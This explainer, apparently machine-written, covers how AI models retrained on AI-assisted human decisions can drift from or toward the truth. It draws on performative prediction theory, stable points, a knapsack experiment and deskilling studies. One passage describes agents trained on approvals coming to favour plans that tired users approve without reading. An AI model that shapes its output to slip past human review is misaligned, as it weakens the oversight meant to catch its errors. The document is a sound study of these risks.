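# Feedback loops between AI models and the human judgment they are trained on

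## What is the feedback loop between AI models and human judgment?

Many AI models learn from human decisions. Software that suggests diagnoses learns from doctors' notes, content filters learn from moderators' rulings, and chat assistants learn partly from the ratings people give to their answers. People increasingly make such decisions with the help of an earlier model. This creates a judgment loop, in which a model influences human decisions, an organisation records them, and a later model trains on the record. The later model learns any mistakes the first one led people to make and may pass them on to its own users, but it also gets better training data where the first model improved people's decisions.

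For example, a clinic might use several years of patient notes, each with a doctor's diagnosis, to fit a model that suggests diagnoses for new patients. Doctors consult the model during appointments. Their new diagnoses go into the same database, and the clinic later fits a replacement model to them. Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024) build their theory on nearly the same case in *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*. They point out that doctors are sometimes wrong, and that finding out what a patient really had is often too slow or too expensive. The company in their example therefore trains on every diagnosis, right or wrong. It also scores the model by how well it matches the doctors, so a model that reproduces a doctor's mistake gets credit for it.

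Ground truth is the correct answer, whether or not anyone has recorded it. In a clinic, it is the illness the patient actually has. A doctor's unaided judgment is the diagnosis she would give without seeing the model's output, and her assisted decision is the one she gives after seeing it. The clinic's database has only ever recorded diagnoses, not the ground truth. Once every doctor consults the model, new entries record assisted decisions instead of unaided judgment.

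### The four links

The loop starts when a model's advice changes a person's decision, which can happen even to experts who are free to ignore it. According to *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, Dratsch and colleagues found that wrong AI suggestions for scoring breast scans made radiologists at every level of experience perform worse. Gaube and colleagues found that bad diagnostic advice lowered physicians' accuracy whether it appeared to come from an AI system or a radiologist, so part of the effect is not specific to AI. The effect also varies with people's attitudes to AI. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators (people who label data for training) corrected labels that an AI system had already filled in. Those who liked AI less were more accurate because they left fewer of its errors uncorrected. However, more than half of the annotators skipped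 the survey on attitudes, so the comparison covers only those who answered it.

The second link is the record of the decision. The clinic's database has fields for the diagnosis and the doctor's name but usually nothing about what was on the screen, so an AI-assisted decision is recorded as a human one. The same thing happens when companies pay people to produce training data. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, note that annotators may hand their work to other AI models or be influenced by their own use of AI. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026) cites a study by Veselovsky and colleagues in which 33–46% of crowd workers used language models for writing tasks.

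Next, the clinic fits a model to the record. The simplest method is imitation, in which training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its output for each past patient is as close as possible to the recorded diagnosis. To retrain, the clinic repeats this with data from the period when the previous model was in use, then deploys the result. In the notation of Sühr and colleagues, the clinic minimises L(Y_M, Y_H), the distance between the model's answers and the humans' answers. It would like to minimise L(Y_M, Y\*), the distance between the model's answers and the ground truth Y\*, but it doesn't have Y\*.

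Chat assistants need another kind of record, since most requests have no single correct answer. Preference training uses a record of approvals, adjusting a model toward answers that people or a stand-in grader rate higher. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how this could go wrong with AI agents, programs that carry out many steps for a user and ask for permission along the way. An alert user reads the agent's plan and sometimes refuses, while a tired one clicks "approve" because the plan reads smoothly. If the developer counts approvals from both as success, training favours plans that are easy to skim, which makes careful reading rarer still. The paper presents this as a potential loop and does not measure it.

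The fourth link closes the circle, as the new model advises doctors and their answers become the next record.

An invented example shows how this can go wrong without anyone noticing. Suppose that 50 of the clinic's patients have a certain infection each year, and that unaided doctors recognise it in 40 of them. The first model learns to flag 36 cases like those but misses four with unusual symptoms, because four examples are too few to learn from. When doctors start using the model, they miss three of the four unusual cases they would otherwise have diagnosed, because the model didn't flag them. That year's record therefore contains 37 infections. When the clinic checks the model, its performance seems to have improved, from matching 36 of 40 recorded infections (90%) to 36 of 37 (97%). But the share of infections that anyone caught has fallen from 80% to 74%. The clinic retrains the model,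 which again misses the unusual pattern, and doctors who rely on it now miss the fourth case too. The record then contains only the 36 infections that the model flags, so the two match completely.

From then on, the system is at a stable point, where retraining returns the same model. The clinic is four patients a year worse off than before it had any software.

With different numbers, the same loop can lead to improvement instead of decline. A model fitted to the work of forty doctors may average out their individual slips and flag infections that a hurried doctor would overlook. If doctors accept those flags, the record improves, and so does the next model trained on it. The clinic's own figures would look much the same in both cases. According to Sühr and colleagues, a company that does not pay to measure the ground truth cannot tell a downward spiral from steady improvement.

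### What "degraded" means

People who worry about this loop often say that AI "degrades" human judgment, which can refer to several kinds of harm. One is a wrong decision made with AI assistance. For example, a doctor who would have recognised an infection on her own sees the model's suggestion and records a different diagnosis. Her ability is intact, so she would still get it right with the software switched off.

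Deskilling is the loss of unaided ability from relying on a tool. It stays hidden while the tool works, because assisted decisions can remain good as the person's own skill decays. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) takes up Lisanne Bainbridge's point, from her 1983 work on automation, that people who judge well only while the assistant is present are the least able to tell when it is wrong. A separate body of experiments tests whether everyday use of AI causes this loss.

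Human judgment can also become less varied even when each decision is reasonable. For example, two doctors who used to suspect different illnesses might now both start from the model's short list. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, cite controlled studies in which generative AI raised the quality or novelty of individual work but reduced the variety across people. They add that nobody has yet studied what happens when this less varied output is used to train the next model.

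Wrong decisions made with the model's help can be enough to sustain the loop. In the invented clinic, the record deteriorated even though no doctor lost any skill. Deskilling makes the loop worse because switching the model off no longer restores the old standard. Narrowing removes the disagreements between colleagues that often reveal errors.

### Model collapse and other loops that look similar

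Writers often treat the judgment loop as a case of model collapse, the loss of variety and accuracy in models that train repeatedly on model-generated data. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, define it as a process in which the output of one generation pollutes the training set of the next. Rare cases disappear first, because a finite sample of a model's output will often contain no examples of them for the next model to learn from. The seriousness of the danger depends partly on how collapse is defined. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers, some of which conflict. Many of the prominent papers also assume that developers delete all their data after each round and train only on the latest model's output, which Schaeffer and colleagues consider unrealistic.

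Model collapse comes from training models on machine output. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno locate the judgment loop "one step upstream, in people". The clinic's database may contain no machine output, since a doctor typed each diagnosis. A developer can protect a text collection against model collapse by filtering out synthetic text, keeping older data or commissioning new human writing. But a filter for synthetic text would remove none of the clinic's diagnoses, and commissioning new ones helps little if the doctors who supply them have already absorbed the model's habits.

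*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it aims to predict. For example, a bank that thinks a customer may default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the effect with a transplant patient whose lungs are failing. A model predicts a 9% chance of survival, but the hospital reserves ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, for patients above 10%. The patient goes without it and dies. After enough such deaths, the hospital retrains the model, and the predicted chance for similar patients drops to zero. The effect can also run in reverse. If a model warns of septic shock and doctors prevent it by treating the patient in time, the warning looks like a false alarm.

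In the intensive care example, the record of the patient's death is accurate, but the prediction helped cause that death. In the clinic example, the patient has an infection whatever the doctor writes down. A missed diagnosis will affect treatment and later health, but it does not change which illness was there to find. Sühr and colleagues name this fixed truth, of which only the human record changes, as a main difference between their framework and earlier work on performative prediction, from which they borrow the idea of stable points. The term "performative prediction" can cover both cases if it means any prediction that changes the data or outcomes on which people later judge and retrain the model.

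Predictive policing falls somewhere between the two, although people often cite it as the standard example of a self-fulfilling forecast. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a police officer who chooses each day between two districts, with odds that follow the crimes logged so far, and who logs whatever crime he finds. If a visit turns up a crime 10% of the time in one district and 11% in the other, the forecast in the long run sends him to the second district every time. The true crime rates in this model stay fixed, but the log becomes skewed because the officer records crime only in the district he visits. Real patrols may also deter crime, as Perdomo and colleagues note, and then the outcome changes as well. Calls from residents reach the log wherever the officer is. They are a stable signal, meaning the part of the recorded data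 that does not depend on the deployed model, and in this model they weaken the runaway effect without removing it.

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts loops into five types by the part of the process that a decision affects. The policing case belongs to a type in which decisions determine which cases reach the training data, much as a lender learns about repayment only from people who got a loan. The clinic differs because every patient reaches the training data, and the decision supplies the answer that the next model will imitate. Pagan and colleagues also conclude that feedback loops can reduce bias as well as entrench it, which fits the clinic's two possible futures.

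### Costs that fall on other people

An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on someone other than the person deciding. In the clinic, the most obvious one falls on the patient, who stays ill when the doctor saves ten minutes by accepting a wrong suggestion from the model. If the disease is contagious, people who never visited the clinic can fall ill too.

Copying a model's answer can also do less visible harm by hiding what someone knows. Suppose a doctor notices an odd rash and has a hunch about it, but records the model's diagnosis anyway. Her colleagues lose a clue that her own diagnosis would have given them. Economists call it herding when people follow others' choices instead of their own information. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) applies the same idea to AI use. In its model, a person's effort produces a private signal that improves her own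 decision and a public signal that adds to general knowledge. AI can replace the private signal, but the public one is then lost, and the person deciding has no reason to consider that loss. *Cognitive Debt* (2026) similarly treats a society's capacity to check AI output as a public good that shrinks a little each time someone lets the model do the thinking.

Lastly, people can damage shared training data by recording a model's answer in place of their own. This harm is a data-quality externality. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) treats a closely related harm as a game. Players can do a task themselves, give it to a generative model or do nothing, and the model's work gets worse as more players use it, because later versions train on its output. Each player who uses the model saves effort, but everyone shares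 the damage. The game assumes this decline, so its size in any real field remains an open question. Baumann and colleagues say AI-assisted diagnosis may suffer little for now, since the advice supports a decision and does not become public text. They expect that this could change as AI-generated content enters health records.

### What the loop needs

The loop can do harm only if people rely on the model, which means more than looking something up. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno reserve the word "delegation" for cases where someone adopts an AI answer in a consequential decision with little checking, little comparison with alternatives, or less independent thought. They concede that studies do not yet establish widespread delegation in this sense, because most measure intentions, willingness or self-reported use. Older research on automation also found that many people distrust machines and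 ignore good advice from them.

The loop also requires that the records not separate assisted decisions from unaided ones. If the clinic knew which diagnoses the doctor made before seeing the AI's output, it could train on those alone or compare the two groups. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), which deals with AI-generated labels in medicine, recommends that developers record the source of each label in mixed collections and that buyers ask vendors where training labels came from. But if the only options for the source were "clinician" and "AI", an assisted diagnosis would still be recorded as "clinician".

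The loop may also have nothing outside it to correct it. In the invented clinic, a laboratory culture would have exposed the missed infections within two days, because its result doesn't depend on the model's suggestion, but only if somebody had ordered it for patients the model passed as healthy. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) simulates 4,000 people who need to keep up with 4,000 changing facts. When they only ask a model, their average payoff rises at first, then sinks back to where it was before the model existed as the training data fill with copies. When they check the model's answer and find the right one themselves if it is wrong, their payoff stays well above that level. In this simulation, checking costs a sixth as much as finding out from scratch. A doctor can check for a broken wrist with an X-ray the same afternoon, but for a patient with vague fatigue, checking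 may cost as much as making the diagnosis.

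## When does retraining on AI-assisted decisions move a model away from the truth?

Most theory about retraining starts from performative prediction. When an organisation deploys a model m, people act on its predictions, so the organisation records different data from what it would have recorded with another model or none. Perdomo and colleagues describe this dependence with a distribution map, D(m), which pairs each possible model with the data that would appear if that model were in use. For the clinic, D(m) consists of the patient notes and diagnoses that doctors would produce while consulting m. The clinic knows only a small part of the map because it sees data only from models it has deployed.

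### Stable points and performative optima

Let L(m, D(n)) be the average error of model m on data that the organisation collected while model n was in use. To retrain, the organisation finds the model with the smallest error on the latest data, deploys it and collects new data. A stable point is a model with the smallest possible error on the data it brings about itself. In symbols, m_S is stable if

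L(m_S, D(m_S)) ≤ L(m, D(m_S)) for every model m.

Fitting a new model to those data returns m_S again. The performative optimum, m_O, is the model with the smallest error when each candidate faces the data that it would itself produce:

L(m_O, D(m_O)) ≤ L(m, D(m)) for every model m.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, explains that stability is much easier to check than optimality. An organisation can check whether a model is stable using only the data from that model. To confirm that the model is optimal, it would also have to know what data every other model would have produced.

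Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. In a version with invented numbers, the coin lands heads 70% of the time when the model forecasts 50%, and each percentage point by which the forecast rises above 50% adds a fifth of a point to the chance of heads. After retraining, the model forecasts 70%, and the coin starts landing heads 74% of the time. The next model forecasts 74%, and the process settles at the stable point of 75%, where the forecast and the frequency agree. But a forecast of 83% has a slightly lower average squared error (0.183 against 0.188), although heads then comes up only 77% of the time, because the exaggerated forecast makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict.

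Even the performative optimum can be inaccurate, because performative stability and performative optimality both measure error against the record, not the ground truth. If every doctor in the clinic entered whatever the model suggested, the model would have no error on its own data. It would be both stable and performatively optimal, even if it were wrong about every patient.

### When retraining settles down

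Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining reaches a stable point if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. They measure the response with a number, r. If two models differ by some distance, the data they produce differ by at most r times that distance. (The distance between two sets of data is the least work it would take to reshape one into the other, as if both were piles of soil.)

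Two more quantities describe the error that training minimises. The curvature, c, is a minimum for how quickly the error steepens as a model moves away from the best fit. When c is large, the data single out one model clearly. The smoothness constant, k, limits how much the slope of the error can change when the model or the data change a little. Retraining converges if

r < c/k.

Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance between any two models by at most rk/c. Because rk/c is less than 1, every starting model leads to the same stable point. In the coin example with squared error, c/k is 1 and r is 0.2, so each round removes four-fifths of the remaining distance to that point.

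If the response to a model's predictions is too strong, retraining may never settle. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a navigation system that recommends the fastest way home from a concert, and so many drivers take the advice that they jam the road. A version that learned from the jam would send everyone down the other road and jam that instead. Perdomo and colleagues construct a similar case in which retraining alternates forever between predicting 1 and predicting 0. They also show that dropping any one of their assumptions can stop retraining from converging. These are worst cases, so a real system that violates one of the assumptions may still settle.

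*Formalizing questions about feedback loops from model predictions* (2021), a blog post on the theory, questions whether people who work with AI always respond weakly to its advice. For example, a doctor who orders a test whenever a risk score exceeds 10% will react to a change from 9.9% to 10.1% but not to one from 20% to 40%.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that any online algorithm, which updates a model as data arrive, converges to stability if its average error approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. The stable result may be a mixture of several models. If many ordinary training methods end up stable, stability is weak evidence that a model is good.

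In theory, if the error changes gradually as the data change, every stable point lies close to a performative optimum, and the weaker the data's response to the model, the closer the two are. But the gap can still be large in practice. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) discusses an example that satisfies the convergence condition, yet retraining settles on a model that maximises the error on the data it gives rise to.

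These results also assume that the organisation sees an answer for every case, but a clinic that trains a model on laboratory results has them only for patients someone chose to test. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) show in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* that retraining on the observed cases alone can distort the process and undermine the guarantee that it converges. They propose training against the worst case within a plausible range for the missing answers, which keeps the model within a bounded distance of the true stable point.

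### Above and below the 45-degree line

Judging whether a stable point is good requires a ground truth, so Sühr and colleagues add one, Y\*, to the theory. The firm that trains the model never sees Y\* and can only match each new model to people's assisted decisions.

Let q be the quality of the model's answers, on a scale where 1 means as good as Y\*. Let A(q) be the average quality of the answers people give after seeing advice of quality q. Sühr and colleagues call A the collaborative characteristic function. The difference A(q) − q is how much people improve on the model's advice, and it can be negative.

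They first assume that the firm copies the assisted decisions perfectly, so the next model's quality is A(q). On a graph of A(q) against q, a 45-degree line marks the points where the two are equal. Where the curve lies above this line, people improve on the advice and the next model learns the improvement. A model of quality 0.70 might lead to decisions of quality 0.78, the model trained on those might lead to 0.82, and so on until the curve meets the line. Where the curve lies below the line, people spoil some good advice, and quality falls with each retraining, for example from 0.90 to 0.86 to 0.83. Stable points always lie on the line, because there people leave the quality unchanged.

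Sühr and colleagues prove that quality never falls from one round to the next if the curve never dips below the line, and never increases if the curve never rises above it. In both cases, the process stops after a finite number of rounds, because quality has an upper and a lower limit and the firm ignores differences below some minimum size.

A real curve could lie partly above the line and partly below it, and then the outcome of retraining depends heavily on the quality of the first model. Suppose a smoothly rising curve crosses the line at 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and lies below it from 0.5 to 0.7 and above it from 0.7 to 0.9. If a firm's first model has a quality of 0.72, retraining raises that quality until it reaches 0.9. If the firm starts at 0.68 with the same staff and training method, the quality falls to 0.5.

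The line compares assisted decisions with the model's advice, not with what people would have decided on their own. In the invented clinic, doctors using the first model caught 74% of infections. This is above the line, since the model alone flagged 72%, but below the 80% the doctors caught unaided. A model that copied their assisted decisions perfectly would have caught 74%, but the retrained model missed the unusual cases again and stayed at 72%.

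Sühr and colleagues account for such imperfect learning by changing the slope of the line. If each new model loses some of the quality in its training data, the system improves only if people add more quality than is lost. If training instead averages out individual mistakes, the system can improve even if people add nothing.

The Living Library's *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis, compared people and AI working together with whichever was better alone. The combination did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people. If this pattern held, retraining on the combined decisions would improve models that are weaker than people and degrade models that are stronger, pulling both toward roughly human quality. The pattern is an average over studies with different tasks and designs, so it may not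 apply to any single task.

People can lose the benefit of good advice by counting the same evidence twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person and an AI system that draw on overlapping information. In this model, a person who neglects the overlap gives too much weight to the shared information. Retraining might make this worse, because a model that learned from doctors' past diagnoses will often agree with a doctor for reasons she already had, and she may mistake its agreement for independent confirmation.

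The curve can also move when a system presents its output differently. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, cite an experiment in which people performed better when a system told them it was handing over a case and hid its own prediction. In another, researchers altered people's judgments by manipulating the confidence score on the screen. Two models of equal quality can therefore lead to different assisted decisions, as Sühr and colleagues acknowledge, and a new screen design could move a system from one side of the line to the other.

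### Why the firm cannot tell which way it is going

Suppose doctors at each of two clinics overrule 5% of their model's suggestions, correcting mistakes at one clinic and introducing them at the other. Both clinics see 95% agreement, and both retrained models match the recorded decisions almost perfectly. When the doctors stop overruling the model, each clinic can tell that its decisions have stabilized, but not how accurate they are.

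Scoring people against an answer key won't reveal a model's errors if the key contains the same ones. For *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) asked 51 high-school students to look for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without help from an AI system. The system had learned from labels in the same public repository that supplied the answer key. If the repository, the AI and a student all missed the disease, the student was marked correct.

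AI help raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% when measured against the repository's labels, a statistically significant gain. A radiologist and two radiology residents then graded the same 50 images without seeing the labels and judged 23 of them indeterminate. On the other 27, AI help raised accuracy against the panel's grades from 78.4% to 80.8%, a gain that could plausibly be chance. This does not prove that the original gain was false, because the second comparison used fewer images, the panelists often disagreed before conferring, and Baltay and colleagues present the panel's grades as a competing expert standard, not as the truth. But a firm that saw only the repository's labels would have had more confidence in its system than the evidence justified.

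A pilot study can mislead as well. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) analyse models that influence their own training sample. In the worst case, the model's predictions hold in the sample but not in the wider population. A handful of pilot clinics could produce such a sample if their doctors have got used to agreeing with the software. Rodemann and colleagues also find that the more a model changes a population, the less reliably an organisation can learn about that population from data.

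### The knapsack experiment

To draw a curve, researchers need a task whose best answer they know, so Sühr and colleagues chose the knapsack problem. Participants saw 18 items, each with a weight and a value, and tried to pack the most valuable selection without exceeding a weight limit. The task is hard for people but requires little training, and a computer can calculate the optimum exactly. The researchers measured quality as the value of the packed items divided by the highest possible value. Packing at random scores about 60%.

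The study had 1,408 participants. The researchers excluded 119 who reloaded the page or used the back button, which left 1,289. Each participant solved ten problems, with three minutes for each. Some worked alone, and others saw suggestions from one of six models, whose average quality ranged from 72% to 92%.

People improved on nearly all of the models. Those who saw suggestions from the worst model, which was 72% accurate, scored 89.4%, and those who saw the best model's suggestions scored 92.6%. People's contribution thus shrank from about 17.5 percentage points to 0.5, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. They therefore place a stable point near 92%. If a firm started with the 72% model and trained a second model that copied people's answers perfectly, the second model would score 89.4%, so most of the improvement would happen in one round.

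This is encouraging, but the gain over people working alone is small. The comparison group without advice scored 90.9%, 1.5 points higher than participants with the worst model. That difference was not statistically significant in a direct comparison, but in a regression that also accounts for the time people spent on each problem, it was 1.3 points, about three times its standard error. So the worst model may have done some harm even though people's answers were far better than its suggestions.

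The stable point is also less certain than a single figure suggests. It comes from the best model in the study, and nobody tested whether people would improve on a model at 97% or make it worse. When the researchers instead counted how often participants found the exact optimum, they found no stable point within the range they tested.

Participants could have done better with the same advice. The screen showed the total value of their own selection and of the model's, but they sometimes submitted the less valuable one. If they had always chosen the better of the two, the curve and its stable point would both have been higher. The gap between what they achieved and what they could have achieved widened as the models improved. With good advice, people followed the model more often, but those who departed from it were more likely to submit something worse.

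Bonuses made no significant difference to the scores of people who had no advice from a model. On top of a base payment of £2, the researchers offered different groups nothing, £0.02, £0.10 or £0.20 for each percentage point above 70%, and average scores stayed between 88.6% and 90%. They did not vary the bonuses among people who had advice, so to conclude that bonuses would not change the curve either, they have to assume that bonuses matter no more with advice than without it.

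Bonuses for accuracy can also reward people for copying the AI. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) cites a result by Bastani and Cachon that paying for accuracy can become prohibitively expensive as AI improves, because people can collect the money by accepting near-perfect suggestions. An employer who wants independent judgment might therefore pay a great deal for copies of the AI's suggestions.

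The main limitation is that Sühr and colleagues trained all six models in the experiment on optimal solutions and never retrained one on participants' answers, which would have required several rounds of experiments. They therefore calculated the path to 92% by combining results from separate groups of people, each of which saw a different model. They checked afterwards that models trained on participants' answers covered a similar range of quality. But such models would also have learned typical human mistakes, which people may find harder to notice than a machine's own. Participants could also use a running total at the top of the screen to tell whether their solution was better than the model's, while a doctor making a diagnosis has no such feedback.

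### Retraining toward a stable signal

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, starts from an assumption about what goes into the record. Part of each recorded answer is a stable signal, s, which does not depend on the deployed model. The rest is the old model's prediction multiplied by a feedback strength, b. If a firm minimises squared error, its new model predicts the average recorded answer, which is s + b × old model. The firm can also add a penalty, p, on large predictions, which shrinks them toward zero. Together this gives

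new model = (s + b × old model) / (1 + p).

Suppose the right answer is 1. Doctors would get it right on their own, but each recorded answer is one-fifth their own judgment and four-fifths the model's prediction. The signal is then 0.2 and the feedback 0.8. Without a penalty, a model that starts at 0 moves to 0.2, then 0.36, then 0.488. Each round closes a fifth of the remaining gap, so the model's predictions approach 1 even though doctors mostly copy them.

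Other feedback strengths lead to different results:

| Signal (s) | Feedback (b) | Penalty (p) | First five models | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0, 0.2, 0.36, 0.488, 0.590 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 0, 0.2, 0.44, 0.728, 1.074 | Grows without limit |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0, 0.133, 0.240, 0.325, 0.394 | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | −0.8 | 0 | 0, 0.2, 0.04, 0.168, 0.066 | 0.11 |

With feedback of 1.2, the model's estimate passes the right answer and keeps growing. A penalty of 0.5 stops the growth but leaves the estimate at 0.67. Feedback is negative when a prediction helps prevent what it predicts, as with the septic shock warning. In the formula, negative feedback makes the estimate swing up and down before settling.

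Retraining converges to s/(1 + p − b) from any starting point if |b| < 1 + p. Without a penalty, this is Perdomo and colleagues' condition, because in this simple case r = |b| and c/k = 1. With a large enough penalty, retraining converges however strong the feedback is. Hardt can therefore cover systems in which the model influences the record far more than the signal does, which the earlier theory mostly could not.

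The end point is very sensitive to the feedback strength, b. With a signal of 0.2 and no penalty, feedback of 0.7 leads to 0.67 and feedback of 0.9 leads to 2, although the right answer is 1 in both cases. For this reason, Hardt claims only that retraining recovers the direction of the signal. If feedback is equally strong for every case, retraining scales all the predictions by the same factor and keeps their order. In his example, clicks on a platform depend 90% on how the model ranks an item and 10% on the item's quality, and repeated retraining eventually ranks the items by quality. Two successive updates are enough to estimate b in this model, and a developer who knows b can correct the scale.

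The order of patients' scores can change if feedback is stronger for some cases than for others. Suppose one patient has a signal of 0.2 and feedback of 0.5, and another has a signal of 0.15 and feedback of 0.8. Retraining converges to a score of 0.4 for the first patient and 0.75 for the second, so the patient with the weaker signal gets the higher score. This could happen in the clinic if doctors relied on the model most for illnesses they rarely see.

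### Signals that fade or were never right

A stable signal can be wrong. Let j be the doctors' unaided judgment and w the weight they give it, with the rest going to the model. Then s is wj and b is 1 − w, and retraining without a penalty ends at j, whatever the truth is. If the doctors would all score a patient at 0.6 without the model when the right answer is 1, the model ends at 0.6. A prejudice that doctors shared before the software arrived is also a stable signal, so retraining recovers it as reliably as expertise.

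Retraining can therefore damage a model that is already better than the people who use it. Suppose the clinic buys a model that gives the right answer, 1, because its developer trained it on laboratory results. The clinic then repeatedly retrains it on the decisions of doctors whose unaided judgment is 0.9 and who give that judgment a weight of one-fifth. The model's answer falls to 0.98, then to 0.964, and eventually approaches 0.9, even though the doctors give its advice a weight of four-fifths.

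The signal may also weaken over time. Hardt proves that if the signal and the feedback both eventually stop changing, and the feedback stays within the limit for convergence, the model settles at the end point set by their new values. So if the doctors' unaided judgment declines from 1 to 0.5, the model's end point declines with it. The theorem takes this decline as given and does not show how using the model might cause it, or how far it would go.

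Doctors can also come to rely more on the model without losing any skill. Suppose they start by giving their own judgment a weight of 0.2 and then halve that weight every round. A model that starts at 0 stalls at about 0.35, even though every doctor would still give the right answer unaided, because the doctors add too little of their own judgment to the record for the model to learn what they know.

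Hardt derives a similar result for language models that train on a mixture of real and model-generated text. Such a model converges to the real text only if the share of real text, added up over all rounds, grows without limit, so the share can shrink over time, but not too fast. If a developer keeps all the old text and adds the same amounts of real and generated text each round, the model still converges, but much more slowly than if it trained only on the latest mixture.

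The basic framework of performative prediction leaves out deskilling because it has no memory, as Kehrenberg and colleagues note. The same model always produces the same data, whether doctors are new to it or have relied on it for ten years. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) includes this history. In its model, people decide how much to rely on AI by comparing their results with and without it, and that choice determines how much they practice. The paper examines when differences in people's initial skill and reliance lead to different long-term outcomes. It models changes in human skill but not retraining of the AI, so it covers only half of the judgment loop.

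*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* takes a model from Acemoglu and co-authors in which the loss of general knowledge also makes the AI's advice worse, because the AI draws on that knowledge. But this ends in collapse only if people cut their effort sharply once AI meets their immediate needs.

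## Does relying on AI make people's own judgment worse?

Relying on AI could make people's judgment worse in two ways. They may accept wrong advice while using the tool, which psychologists call automation bias. Researchers measure this by comparing people who get wrong advice with people who get none. People may also lose skill, known as deskilling, and so do worse without the tool. Researchers measure this by taking the tool away and comparing its former users with people who never had it.

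Experiments have found automation bias in experts as well as beginners. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes a study by Jussupow and colleagues in which both novice physicians and experienced radiologists made more wrong diagnoses with wrong AI advice than with no advice. In experiments by Shaw and Nave, people barely checked an AI's suggestions before accepting them, and they said they felt more confident even when it had made mistakes. Physicians in a study by Abdel-Karim and colleagues reflected more critically when a system contradicted them and more shallowly when it agreed. Shallow reflection is a problem in a judgment loop because the model has often learned the doctors' own mistakes.

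### A school experiment that measured both

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) studied nearly 1,000 students in about fifty mathematics classes at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practiced, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Some classes practiced with only their textbooks and notes. Others had a chatbot built on GPT-4 that resembled ChatGPT. A third group had a guided tutor, built on the same model but instructed to give hints instead of answers. Its instructions also included the correct solutions and a list of common student mistakes provided by the teachers.

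During practice, the textbook group earned 28% of the marks. The plain chatbot raised this by 14 points (a relative gain of 48%) and the guided tutor by 36 points (127%). On the exam, the textbook group averaged 32%. Students who had practiced with the plain chatbot scored 5 points lower (a relative loss of 17%), while those who had used the guided tutor did about as well as the textbook group.

When the researchers repeatedly asked the plain chatbot for the answers to the practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time. The preprint, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, uses a regression to estimate how these errors affected practice scores. On problems that the chatbot always got right, its users scored about 36 points higher than the textbook group. On problems where it always reasoned wrongly, the regression implies that they scored about 9 points lower. Scoring lower because of the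 chatbot's errors is automation bias, and a more accurate chatbot would have caused less of it.

But the chatbot's logical errors did not clearly affect how far its users fell behind on the exam. Bastani and colleagues conclude that the students did worse mainly because they had used the chatbot as a crutch. The most common message they sent it was "What is the answer?" A chatbot that was never wrong might therefore have done much the same harm. Students who had used the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those with the guided tutor overestimated how well they had done on the exam.

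These students failed to learn a skill rather than losing one they already had. In a judgment loop, the clinic's current doctors could lose their skills, while the doctors who replace them could fail to learn those skills at all.

### Practice, feedback and persistence

The simplest explanation for weaker skill is a lack of practice. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, traces deskilling to repeated automation bias. Handing a single task to the AI may be reasonable and even efficient, but doing so repeatedly erodes the skill.

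People who hand over a task also make fewer mistakes, so they have fewer to learn from. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used before. A random half had an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 and had not finished the tasks significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Screen recordings showed that the programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, which Shen and Tamkin think is why they learned more.

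The programmers used the assistant in different ways. Four had it write all their code and averaged 39% on the quiz. Another four repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code and averaged 24%. Seven asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors, and they averaged 65%, close to the group without AI. Two had the assistant write code, then questioned it until they understood the result, and they averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so the differences in their scores may partly reflect who was more curious or more able to begin with.

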